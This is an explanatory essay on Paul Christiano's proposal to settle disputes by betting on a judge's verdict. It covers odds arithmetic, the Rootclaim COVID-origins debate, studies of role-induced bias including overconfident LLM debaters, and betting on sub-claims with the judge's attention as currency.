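# Christiano's "Of arguments and wagers": settling disputes by betting on a judge's verdict

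## The problem the proposal addresses, and how it differs from ordinary betting

Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2020) is a short essay about how one person can judge a dispute between two people who know more about it than she does. In its main example, Alice thinks a higher minimum wage would be a cost-effective way to fight poverty, Bob disagrees, and each hopes to convince Judy. If Judy had their background knowledge and as much time as they have spent on the question, she could hear all the arguments and decide for herself. Usually she has far less time, and she may not understand the relevant considerations.

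Christiano proposes that Alice and Bob bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard them out. If either refuses the bet, Judy can treat the matter as settled and spend her time on something else. If both accept, she listens and rules, and whoever she agrees with collects the money. From the odds the two will accept, she can also estimate roughly how likely each side is to convince her, even in disputes she never hears. Christiano then extends the bets to the smaller claims inside an argument and replaces the dollars with minutes of Judy's time.

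Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He wrote the essay in 2014, added it to his blog ai-alignment.com years later, and crossposted it to the forum LessWrong on 10 January 2020. An undated copy is in the archive of Arbital, a defunct website for explanatory articles. He was motivated by what he called an exotic application, delegating decisions to very intelligent machines. The machines would do the arguing, and the scarce resource would be the human overseer's attention rather than machine time, as in later proposals for AI debate, where two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. He thought the scheme was simple enough to build, so that "eventually we'll hopefully see how it works and why it fails". Most of the relevant evidence comes from people who were not trying to test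 the scheme.

### Odds, and the norm of betting on beliefs

Odds express a probability. Someone who bets on a claim at 2:1 risks $2 to win $1. She breaks even if she wins two times out of three, because two wins of $1 cover one loss of $2. If she cares only about the money, she will take the bet when she thinks her chance of winning is above 2/3. In general, odds of a:b imply a probability of a/(a+b), so 1:1 implies 50% and 4:1 implies 80%.

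The idea that people should back their beliefs at such odds is much older than Christiano's essay. In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which hosted his blog, called this inappropriate for a journalist. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that willingness to bet signals honest belief, because a bet costs more to someone who is bluffing than to someone who means what he says. The bet also did not have to make Silver a partisan, since he should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, between 3:1 and 4:1, and a coin toss could have picked the side. Tabarrok also suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a random side and tell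 him which only after the election, so that he would have a reason to forecast accurately and no reason to favour a candidate.

Robin Hanson, another economist, compared betting with arguing in "Bets Argue", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The defence of his view in the comments is that arguing seldom benefits the person who does it, but people spend time and effort on it to persuade others, and they could spend money on bets for the same reason. The argument is also that, other things equal, people bet more on what they believe more strongly, so listeners can reasonably take notice. In "Why Do Bets Look Bad?" Hanson adds that a norm of respecting bets would reduce insincere claims, and wonders why so few groups have one.

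The main objection comes from a commenter on the same post, who imagines needing an electronic circuit. One designer draws something and bets that it works; another draws something and supplies a competent-looking analysis. The first may only be "buying persuasiveness with money", without believing that his circuit works. Even if he does believe it, his confidence is weak evidence unless he has a record of being right, and a designer with that record wouldn't need the bet. Christiano accepts part of this. He writes that Alice would probably risk $0.10 to win $0.01, whatever she believes, if that helped her to convince Judy. Those odds would imply that she is 91% sure, but she risks at most ten cents to give that impression, so he proposes raising the stakes.

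Other critics worry about how the norm affects people with unusual ideas. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Bryan Caplan, who quotes him in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, replies that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Eli Dourado's *Some points on betting* broadly accepts Tabarrok's slogan but warns that the norm probably pushes people towards conventional views, even though some of the wild claims it discourages would have turned out to be true. This worry is strongest for bets at even money. If someone has an idea that would matter a great deal if it were right, but has a one-in-ten chance of being right, she has no reason to bet on it at even money, though she could honestly bet at 1:9.

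People bet or decline to bet for reasons unconnected with what they believe, so Caplan overstates the case when he also claims, in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, that people who refuse to bet at all show that deep down they know they don't know what they are talking about. The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in the LessWrong post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, notes that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor has at stake. The post's example is Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. If they did exist, he would lose the bet but could take pride in having taken part in their discovery.

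### When there is nothing to bet on

The norm also assumes that people who disagree can find an event that would settle the question. Christiano had trouble finding one himself in November 2021, when he discussed AI progress and looked for bets with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expected much more abrupt progress than Christiano did. Yudkowsky named several outcomes that he thought fitted Christiano's picture of the future better than his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky expected the world to end first, so it was hard to write terms under which he could win and have time to benefit.

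Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the one bet that he and Yudkowsky agreed on, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as a flat 16%. They staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, the amount for giving the event twice the other person's probability. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won.

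Even this bet had an ambiguous deadline. On that market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had to discuss whether the deadline was the end of 2025 or the start of that summer's contest, because the two men had used both. The bet also had little to do with their real disagreement. Christiano called it a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and thought it was not very relevant to deep facts about intelligence or to whether progress would be continuous. He wrote that other questions were relevant to those things, but the two could not find a disagreement on any of them that they could bet on.

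### Betting on a verdict

An ordinary bet is settled by a later fact, so we can call it an event bet. A verdict bet is a bet on what a judge will conclude after hearing the arguments, so it needs no outside event. It can therefore be used for a question like Alice and Bob's. Economists will keep publishing figures on wages and employment, but no later event will settle whether something is a "cost-effective way to fight poverty." Judy can still hear the case and say which side she finds more convincing. At least one software project, Chainlink's hackathon entry *TrialByFire*, has tried to build a market on the same principle. It takes stakes on subjective questions, such as whether online collectives called DAOs should have legal standing, and an AI judge rules after AI advocates have argued both sides.

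A verdict bet also answers part of the circuit objection. The designer can bet that his circuit works without ever explaining why, but if he bets that Judy will agree with him after a hearing, he has to be ready to present his analysis where his rival can attack it.

What the verdict bet gives up is the direct link to the truth. Alice and Bob are betting on Judy's belief, in Christiano's words "not about the facts on the ground". Suppose Alice is 95% sure that she is right about the minimum wage, and expects Judy to reach the correct answer 70% of the time. Alice wins if she is right and Judy sees it, or if she is wrong and Judy misses it:

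0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

So Alice should bet at only slightly better than 2:1, although she would bet at up to 19:1 if the event itself settled the bet. If Judy's rulings were no better than coin tosses, Alice's chance of winning would be one half however strong her evidence, and the odds would contain no information about the minimum wage. The scheme can save Judy the work of reaching a verdict, but the odds are only as good a guide to the subject as her verdicts would be.

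Tabarrok's way of keeping a forecaster honest, which is to have him bet on a random side, doesn't help here either. Silver could do this because his only job was to forecast the election. Alice and Bob each argue for the side they have money on, which gives them a reason to look for good arguments, but also for bad arguments that Judy won't see through.

### The Rootclaim debate

One large verdict bet on a real question was about the origin of COVID-19. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies explicit probability calculations to disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. If no future event would reveal the answer, the two sides would debate before judges they had both accepted. The terms require both sides to put their stakes in escrow before the debate starts. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus escaped from a laboratory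 in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, bet that it had passed to people from animals (zoonosis).

The fullest account by an observer is Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The contestants paid them $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. The three sessions covered epidemiology, viral genetics and how to combine the evidence. Each session included time for questions from the judges and between the debaters. Each judge ruled separately and could declare a draw. Both ruled for Miller.

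Miller's reasons for accepting show the difference between a verdict bet and an event bet. His research had left him more than 90% convinced that the laboratory theory was false. But when he weighed the risk to his savings, he assumed only an 80% chance that a smart, unbiased person would side with him after seeing all the evidence. If the two judges' votes were independent, the chance that both would go against him was 20% squared, or 4%. Judges who sit through the same debate tend to make the same mistakes, so by his figures the risk was between 4% and 20%. He told Alexander that he wasn't very worried about being wrong on the science, and that his biggest fear was that he would perform badly under pressure in the debate.

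Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave the laboratory theory a higher probability than before. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) he blamed the loss on how the judges had handled the numbers. He argued that Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme figures and Miller had not, so when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides and in effect averaged them, the result favoured Miller. The judges described their reasoning differently. Stansifer wrote some 30,000 words on the evidence, and added a calculation only because he had criticised Rootclaim's at length and thought it fair to attempt his own. Wilf was still contesting the outcome in a reply to Alexander that April. He also thought that Miller's skill as a debater might have outweighed the evidence, and wanted any future debate to be in writing.

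This is the natural complaint about a verdict bet, and the ruling alone can't show whether it is justified. The judges do have some outside support. Alexander reports that a team of experienced forecasters who studied the question at about the same time came out 75–25 for zoonosis, and that a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists leaned the same way, though he notes possible problems with the survey.

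Christiano's scheme aims to inform Judy and doesn't require Alice to change her mind when she loses, so Wilf's refusal to change his does not count heavily against it. The debate did inform people who were undecided. Alexander went from about 50–50 to 90–10 for zoonosis. The debate gives less support to the other half of Christiano's idea, that Judy can often read the odds and skip the hearing. Onlookers bet on who would win, and their market opened at 70–30 for the laboratory side, then moved towards Miller as the videos came out. Someone who relied on the opening odds would have leaned towards the side that lost. However, those odds came from spectators. The two men with $100,000 at risk had bet at even money, which revealed little more than that each expected to win.

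## How a single bet decides whether the judge hears the case

Christiano starts with an even-money bet, $100 against $100. If Alice refuses, the case is closed, but Judy learns only that Alice thinks she is more likely to lose than to win. To get a numerical estimate of each side's chance of winning, Judy asks each side for the worst odds they would accept. The probability those odds imply is that side's stated chance of winning.

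Suppose Alice says she has a 70% chance of winning and Bob says he has a 30% chance. They agree about what Judy would probably decide, so she can adopt their estimate and skip the hearing. If Bob instead says 50%, they disagree, because he is giving Alice only a 50% chance. The gap between their estimates is the sum of the two stated chances minus one, which is 0.2 here.

A gap between the odds Alice and Bob will accept allows arbitrage: Judy can bet with both of them and profit whoever wins. In Christiano's scheme, she keeps raising the stakes until the odds clear or her guaranteed profit is large enough to pay for her time. The odds clear when Alice and Bob will bet only at nearly the same odds, and Judy then uses those odds as her estimate. If the profit grows large enough first, she takes both bets and hears the arguments.

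Judy has to raise the stakes because exaggerating costs little on a small bet like Alice's ten-cent one. Suppose that looking confident to Judy is worth $5 to Alice. If Alice overstates her chance of winning by ten percentage points, she overpays by a tenth of the payout, which is the total the winner receives, including the winner's own stake. With a payout of $10, she overpays by only $1, so her stated chance means very little. With a payout of $1,000, she overpays by $100, and she has no reason to exaggerate by more than half a point.

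Larger stakes also make most people more cautious, so the gap tends to shrink as the payout grows. The odds can therefore clear while Alice and Bob still disagree. If they had unlimited money and didn't mind risk, even a tiny gap would pay for a hearing once the stakes were large enough.

### The price of a hearing

Christiano gives the rule in words. Restated as a formula, Judy hears the case when

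gap × payout ≥ the cost of her time.

Suppose Alice says her chance of winning is *p*, Bob says his is *r*, and the bet pays *W*. Alice will pay up to *pW* for a bet that returns *W* if she wins, and Bob will pay up to *rW* for the opposite bet. Judy collects (*p* + *r*)*W* and gives *W* to the winner, so she keeps (*p* + *r* − 1)*W*, which is the gap times the payout.

Suppose Alice and Bob each claim a 60% chance of winning, a hearing takes 30 minutes, and Judy values her time at $1 a minute. Bob's claim gives Alice a 40% chance, 20 percentage points less than she gives herself, so the payout has to be $150 for that gap to cover Judy's $30. Alice and Bob each put in $90, which is 60% of $150, and stand to gain $60. Judy collects $180, pays the winner $150 and keeps $30.

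The judge keeps $30 whichever way she rules, so the money gives her no reason to favour either side. If she had bet only against Alice, she would have profited by ruling for Bob.

The stakes needed depend heavily on how much the two sides disagree. If both claim 90%, the gap is 0.8 and a payout of $37.50 covers the same half hour. If both claim 51%, the payout has to be $1,500, and each side must risk $765. People who nearly agree therefore rarely get a hearing, which is sensible because Judy would learn little from it about which forecast was better.

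The formula also requires Judy to know the cost of a hearing before she holds it. Christiano suggests that she could guess, that Alice and Bob could bet on how long she will take to reach a conclusion, or that their bets could specify how much effort she will need before she agrees with one of them. He writes that he doesn't know which would work best.

### Why the arguers may prefer to talk it out

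In the 60% example, one arguer wins $60 and the other loses $90, so together they always lose the $30 that Judy gains. If each is equally likely to win, each loses $15 on average. Even by their own estimates they only break even, since a 60% chance of winning $60 offsets a 40% chance of losing $90. If they had bet directly against each other at even money with the same payout, each would have expected to gain $15, but Judy takes all of that expected gain as her fee.

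This gives Alice and Bob a reason to settle the disagreement themselves, which Christiano calls "talking it out". They could do more research, consult an expert, ask Judy's friends what she tends to find convincing, or pay her for a short opinion on one key issue. If a $10 consultation brought them to the same estimate, together they would save $20 compared with the hearing. Judy would get better odds without spending half an hour hearing the case.

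Alice and Bob only need to agree on how likely Judy is to accept the claim. Alice could still believe that Bob is wrong about the minimum wage while accepting that he would probably win.

### Whether the odds reflect belief or money

In the comments on Christiano's essay, a reader called cousin_it objected that the clearing odds "won't reflect the probability of anything", because they depend so much on which arguer is more willing to take risks. The comment treats this as much the same as being richer. (It also raises the separate worry that the arguers might cooperate to mislead Judy.)

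A standard model shows how large the effect of wealth can be. It assumes that bettors have logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of their money is worth the same to them and they never risk losing everything. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive the price at which a market of such bettors clears. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if Alice wins. At price *m*, a bettor with wealth *w* who gives Alice a chance *p* wants to buy

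*q* = (*w*/*m*) × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

tickets, where a negative number means selling. The market clears when purchases equal sales. That happens when *m* is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose Alice thinks she has a 0.8 chance of convincing Judy, and Bob thinks Alice's chance is 0.4. If they are equally rich, the price is 0.6. If Alice has nine times as much money as Bob, the price is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. If Alice had $900 and Bob had $100, Bob would stake about $47, nearly half his money, and the price would still be close to Alice's belief. Judy would estimate Alice's chance at 76% instead of 60%, although nobody had learned anything new about the case.

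The odds do reflect the bettors' beliefs, since in this model the price always lies between the two, but the objection is correct that the odds are distorted. In larger markets the distortion is often mild. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, find that for a broad class of models prices are usually close to the traders' average belief. With only two bettors, the distortion can be larger because one of them can easily hold most of the money.

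Wealth is also a better guide to whose belief deserves more weight if it was won in earlier bets rather than inherited. If Alice and Bob start with $100 each, trade at 0.6, and Alice wins, she ends up with about $133 and Bob with about $67. Her belief would then get two-thirds of the weight in their next dispute, because she had forecast Judy's verdict better. Christiano expects the scheme to work best when the same people often argue about similar topics, and this is one possible reason.

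Christiano replied to cousin_it that there is no problem if one arguer is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If the people who expect her to accept a claim would together risk less than that, he thinks she is "basically inevitably stuck" unless she risks some of her own attention. She could do that by giving the arguers a budget of her minutes to bet with.

This reply understates how much the arguers may have to risk. In the 60% example, each risks $90 to buy $30 worth of Judy's time. Two logarithmic bettors with $100 each and the beliefs above couldn't buy that hearing if they cared only about the money, because Judy could collect at most about $17 from them at any payout. With $1,000 each, a payout of about $80 would be enough. So the reply works when the arguers are rich compared with the cost of a hearing. Otherwise, Judy has to rely on odds that may mostly reflect one person's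 wealth. Equal budgets of minutes would remove the difference in wealth, but a bolder arguer would still influence the odds more than a timid one.

Another commenter, Sebastian Marshall, pointed out that an opponent's willingness to bet is evidence that you are wrong. Marshall wrote that even when 99% sure of something, he would hesitate to bet on it at 80:1. If he risked $80 to win $1 and his 99% were accurate, he would gain $0.19 on average. But if someone is prepared to take the other side after careful thought, he suspects that the chance he has made an error is above 1 in 50. At 1 in 50, he would lose $0.62 on average.

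If Alice and Bob both reason like this, each will move towards the other's estimate as soon as they see each other's offers. Some disagreements would then be resolved before Judy had spent any time on them, and the odds would combine what both arguers know. A disagreement that remains suggests that at least one of them has little confidence in the other's judgement.

### Can arguers predict a verdict?

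The scheme saves Judy little time if both sides routinely expect to win. The most relevant evidence on whether people are this optimistic comes from experiments on why lawsuits fail to settle. The experiments asked people to predict a judge's decision, though they were unrelated to Christiano's proposal.

Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both knew that they had the same material and that a judge had already valued the case. Before bargaining, each privately wrote down a guess at the judge's award, which was $30,560. According to McAdams (1998), a law professor who surveyed this research, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants'. Because both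 sides had read the same evidence, the difference can't be explained by one side knowing more.

The same researchers then varied when people learned their roles, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some students learned their roles before reading the case, and others only after reading it and predicting the award. According to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the students had 30 minutes to settle, with simultaneous offers every five minutes, and each round without agreement cost both sides a further $5,000 in simulated legal fees. They also earned a $1 bonus if their prediction was within $5,000 of the judge's figure. McAdams reports that 94% of pairs settled when they learned their roles after reading, against 72% when they learned them before. The two sides' predictions differed only when they knew their roles before reading.

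That is a problem for the verdict bet, since Alice and Bob have usually chosen their sides long before Judy asks them for odds. Those students, however, were playing litigants and predicting a sum of money. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied a situation closer to arguing before Judy, using data from 391 law students who were randomly assigned to act as counsel for either side or as a justice in a mock Supreme Court argument. Afterwards they predicted who would win the real case. More than 50% of the petitioner's counsel predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with less than 20% of the respondent's counsel, and the justices were in between. In most of the classes, the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less.

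In Engel and Glöckner's *Role Induced Bias in Court*, participants acted as prosecutor or defence counsel and then predicted a court's ruling. Their predictions remained biased even though they expected a substantial payment for accuracy and had already given up the role. This weakens a possible defence of betting, that people would predict more soberly than in the previous exercise if they could lose money by being wrong.

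Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured this more directly for AI systems. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, they ran 60 three-round debates among ten large language models on six policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning as a percentage. Since one side must lose, the two estimates should average about 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing the other side's case, and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished at 75% or more.

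The average gap in Judy's rule grew from 0.46 to 0.67. At the opening gap, a payout of about $65 would pay for a $30 hearing, and by the end $45 would be enough. College debaters in an earlier study cited by Prasad and Nguyen put their chances of winning at 65% on average. That would be a gap of 0.3, though their answers varied much more than the models' did.

When two copies of the same model debated, there was no difference in skill, but their confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50% on average but ended at 57.1%. In another version, each copy could see the other's stated confidence, which should have made them less sure if they reasoned as Marshall does. They finished at 74.2%, almost the same as when they couldn't see each other's confidence.

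These "bets" were only stated confidences, and the models lost nothing when they were wrong. The AI judges also disagreed with each other about who had won, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on an identical debate, so we can't tell from the experiment how well any one model predicted its results. Even so, the two sides' forecasts were incompatible. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may be better calibrated.

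If arguers in Christiano's scheme were this overconfident, Judy would hold more hearings than she needed. Alice and Bob would pay her for them, but she would still lose the time she was trying to save. Repeated losses might eventually make the arguers more modest. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, doubt that this happens quickly, because people who do worse than they expected can blame the judge. Wilf's reaction to losing the Rootclaim debate fits that pattern.

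The odds would also be less informative, although Judy could correct for some of this. Suppose Alice's true chance is 60% and both sides overstate their own chances by 15 points. Alice states 75%, and Bob states 55%, which implies 45% for Alice. The midpoint is still 60%. But if only Alice exaggerates, the midpoint rises to 67.5%, so Judy would need to know who exaggerates more. The models differed in this respect, with average opening confidence ranging from 65% to 79%. If the most and least confident models debated each other, the midpoint would favour the more confident one by about seven points even if they were equally good debaters.

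A simple remedy worked well in one experiment. Babcock and colleagues repeated the accident case with 49 pairs of business students and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own side before they predicted the award. The average difference between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in those pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling people about the bias had not helped in the researchers' earlier work. The people who were told expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Spamann's students likewise ignored a reminder to answer as neutral observers.

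Judy could ask for such a list before she takes any bets. A similar instruction had a smaller effect on the language models. When Prasad and Nguyen told them to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose only from 67% to 70% during the debate. The gap at the end would still have been about 0.4, enough to pay for a 30-minute hearing with a payout of $75.

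## How bets on sub-claims stretch the judge's time

A bet on the whole question saves Judy a hearing only if the arguers come to agree on the odds. Otherwise, she has to listen to the entire case, which may be too long or too technical for her. Christiano therefore lets the arguers bet on the smaller claims that their arguments depend on.

Anyone can make a claim at any time. Alice might give Judy a short report on what a certain study implies about the minimum wage. Bob can answer with a counterclaim he thinks represents the evidence better, such as that the study's analysis is so poor that Judy should ignore it. They then bet on which statement she would prefer, just as they would bet on the main question. If the odds clear, Judy uses them to estimate what she would have believed had she checked, and returns to the main argument. If a large enough gap remains, she holds a hearing on the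 study and keeps the profit. Alice and Bob may make further claims during that hearing and dispute them the same way, so Judy never has to take in the whole argument at once.

### How Judy judges a sub-claim

Judy picks whichever statement would be a more helpful summary in the original argument. Often this depends on a fact, but Alice and Bob can also dispute which wording better captures the nuances. Because Judy only compares the two statements, a poor summary can win if the other is worse. If Alice exaggerates what the study found and Bob dismisses it outright, either could have done better with an accurate summary.

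Judy can use everything she learned during the argument, but she must read each claim as she would have read it at the start. Christiano's example is the claim "The ellipsoid algorithm is efficient". Computer scientists call this optimisation algorithm efficient because it runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but it is slow in practice. If Judy would have taken "efficient" to mean fast, Bob can't win by explaining the technical meaning afterwards.

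The rule matters because Judy relies on many unchallenged claims as she first understood them. If Bob could define his words later, he could mislead her and still win any bet on what he had said. But she may find it hard to remember how she would have read a word before she spent an hour learning about it.

### Counting trees

Christiano illustrates the process with an argument about how many trees there are in North America. Alice and Bob are experts, and Judy knows nothing about the subject.

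Suppose first that Alice and Bob both know all the facts and Alice lies. They split the total into figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too, and Bob disputes it. If she won't bet much on it, the odds settle in Bob's favour. Otherwise they split the area again, perhaps into east and west of the Mississippi, and continue until they disagree about a single hill, a dispute Judy can easily judge. The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, so 25 halvings would leave less than one square kilometre. Alice can foresee this outcome, so she has little reason to bet on the lie.

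Some computer systems settle disputes in this way, although their designers weren't testing Christiano's scheme. *opML* (2024) describes a way to check machine-learning programs for a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. If two parties run the same program and get different results, they compare their results at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error is in the second half, and if they disagree, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, which takes about 30 halvings for a program with a billion steps, and the blockchain checks that step. In TrueBit, a similar system described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the judges always compute correctly but have "extremely limited computational bandwidth", much like Judy.

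Each step of a program has one correct result, so an error is obvious once the parties find it. But Alice could make her lie harder to catch by spreading it evenly across the hills. If her total is 10% too high, her count for at least one hill must be at least 10% too high, but none may be off by more than that. Judy then has to count accurately enough to notice a 10% error.

If Alice and Bob are both honest but have different information, they may agree on some of the estimates after discussion, and Judy can use those. They bet on the rest as before, except that each is now highly confident of winning rather than certain. Christiano adds that geography probably isn't the best way to divide the question, and that Alice and Bob might instead compare different estimation methods or count each type of tree separately.

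*Mapping tree density at a global scale* (Crowther, Glick and colleagues, 2015) used about 430,000 ground measurements to estimate that the world has 3.04 trillion trees. The previous estimate, from satellite images, was about 400 billion. The sub-claim that the Amazon basin alone has 390 billion trees, from a survey based on 1,170 ground measurements, had already cast doubt on that figure. It would have left only about ten billion trees for the rest of the world, and Judy could see that this was implausible without knowing much about forests.

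Narrowing the dispute to a single hill would have been less useful. Glick, Bettigole and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially-explicit models of global tree density*, explain that the new map is precise for the whole world but less accurate for smaller areas, and that nobody should rely on it even for small countries. An expert who used it could be right about the total but wrong about the hill. Honest experts would do better to bet on whether satellite images or ground measurements are the better guide. Judy would then have to judge a method, which is harder for her to get right than a count.

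They would also need to say what they mean by a tree. According to Glick and colleagues, the US forest inventory counts only trunks at least 12.7 cm across, while most international inventories start at 10 cm. If Bob's figure depends on the higher threshold, he should say so in his claim, because otherwise Judy will use her own understanding of "tree".

### Betting with the judge's minutes

In a long argument with many bets, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. Judy hands out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the whole question. She holds a hearing when her guaranteed profit in points exceeds the minutes it will take, so the hearings can't use more time than she set aside. Anyone who runs out of points can no longer make claims or use her time. This stops people from repeatedly forcing hearings and losing them,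 but it can also silence someone who is right but unlucky.

To limit the role of luck, Christiano suggests staking at most 1/√*N* of the pool on each of *N* comparable claims. With a pool of 600 points, or ten hours, and 100 claims, the limit is a tenth of the pool, or 60 points. If Alice and Bob each stake 60 points at even money on every claim, and each is equally likely to win, every bet moves Alice's total up or down by 60 points and has a variance of 60², or 3,600. If the bets are independent, their variances add up to 360,000, so the standard deviation of Alice's total is √360,000, or 600 points, which is the whole pool. In general, *N* bets of *s* points have a standard deviation of *s*√*N*, which equals the pool when *s* is the pool divided by √*N*.

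Sensible stakes are therefore well below the limit. If Alice and Bob started with 300 points each and bet 60 at a time, one of them would go bankrupt after 25 bets on average, even if they were equally good. If they bet 20 at a time, it would take 225 bets on average, so they would probably get through all 100 claims.

At the ceiling, with a gap of 0.2, the saving in Judy's time is fourfold at most. A stake of 60 points leads to a payout of 120, of which Judy's profit is 24, enough for a 24-minute hearing. Hearing all 100 claims would take 2,400 minutes, four times the 600 in the pool. Judy could hold 25 hearings before the pool was empty, and Alice and Bob would have to settle the other 75 claims themselves. Christiano's measure would suggest a tenfold saving, because he treats the total stake as the time Judy would have needed to evaluate every claim, and each arguer's stakes add up to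 6,000 points, ten times the pool. With the safer stake of 20 points, each hearing could last only eight minutes, and all 100 would take 800 minutes, not much more than the pool holds.

Robin Hanson had already suggested an "audit lottery" for judging bets that are too small to pay for a judge. It was part of his proposal for betting markets on scientific questions in *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990). In his example, a market on whether it will rain holds $10 and can spend at most 10% of that on judging, but the meteorologist charges $5. The market gambles its $10 at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, the bets are worth five times as much and it can pay the meteorologist. If it loses, the bets are worthless and nobody has to judge them.

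Alice and Bob could do the same with their 20-point bets. If a claim would take 24 minutes to hear, they could agree to a one-in-three chance of a hearing, with triple the stakes. Judy would spend eight minutes per claim on average, and Alice and Bob would still have to take the possibility of a hearing seriously every time. However, their totals would depend more on luck.

### Nested and correlated claims

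Christiano expects much larger savings when each claim rests on further claims. Suppose bets let Judy cover 2,400 minutes' worth of claims with 600 minutes of attention, as in the example at the ceiling. If bets on the next level down save her the same proportion, those 600 minutes cover 9,600 minutes of argument, and a third level raises that to 38,400 minutes, or 640 hours. The saving grows exponentially with the number of levels. The tree example works similarly, since each split doubles the number of areas but adds only one dispute for Judy to follow.

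Errors also build up across levels. If Judy is right 95% of the time at each level, and each conclusion depends on the one below it, she will be right about 86% of the time after three levels. The calculation also assumes that the arguments aren't circular and don't contain a mistake that neither side can find.

The 1/√*N* limit depends on the bets being independent, which sub-claims in a real argument often aren't. If Alice trusts satellite images and Bob trusts ground measurements, the same disagreement will affect their figures for every region. If Judy misunderstands the methods, she may rule for the wrong person every time. When every pair of bets has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation becomes

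*s*√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*).

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of 100 bets of 60 points raises the standard deviation of each arguer's total result from 600 points to about 1,980. To bring it back to 600, Alice and Bob would have to cut their stakes to about 18 points per bet. Adding more claims would hardly help, because each arguer's total stakes could never exceed about 3.2 times the pool. At a gap of 0.2, those stakes would pay for hearings at most about 1.3 times as long as the pool alone would pay for, so nearly all of the saving at that level would disappear. Alice and Bob could avoid some of this loss by first settling what the claims have in common as a separate bet.

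### An experiment with historical claims

Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues (2019) described the closest thing to a field test, an experiment on predicting one researcher's conclusions, in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Their inspiration was iterated amplification, Christiano's later proposal for extending human judgement by delegating parts of a task, and they weren't trying to test his betting scheme. They called their work an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment.

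The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, including one that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate of each claim's accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers paid them a base sum plus an amount based on how far they outperformed the group's combined forecast. Van Nostrand had six hours to judge eight of the claims, selected at random. The forecasters didn't know which claims she would judge, so they had a reason to predict all of them carefully.

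One group had 19 people recruited through forecasting platforms and the effective altruism community. Their combined forecasts scored about as well as a 70% forecast for an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own initial estimates scored about as badly as a 5% forecast for such an event. A second group, of online crowdworkers, did no better than her initial estimates, but they were at a disadvantage in predicting her verdicts because they didn't know she would be the judge.

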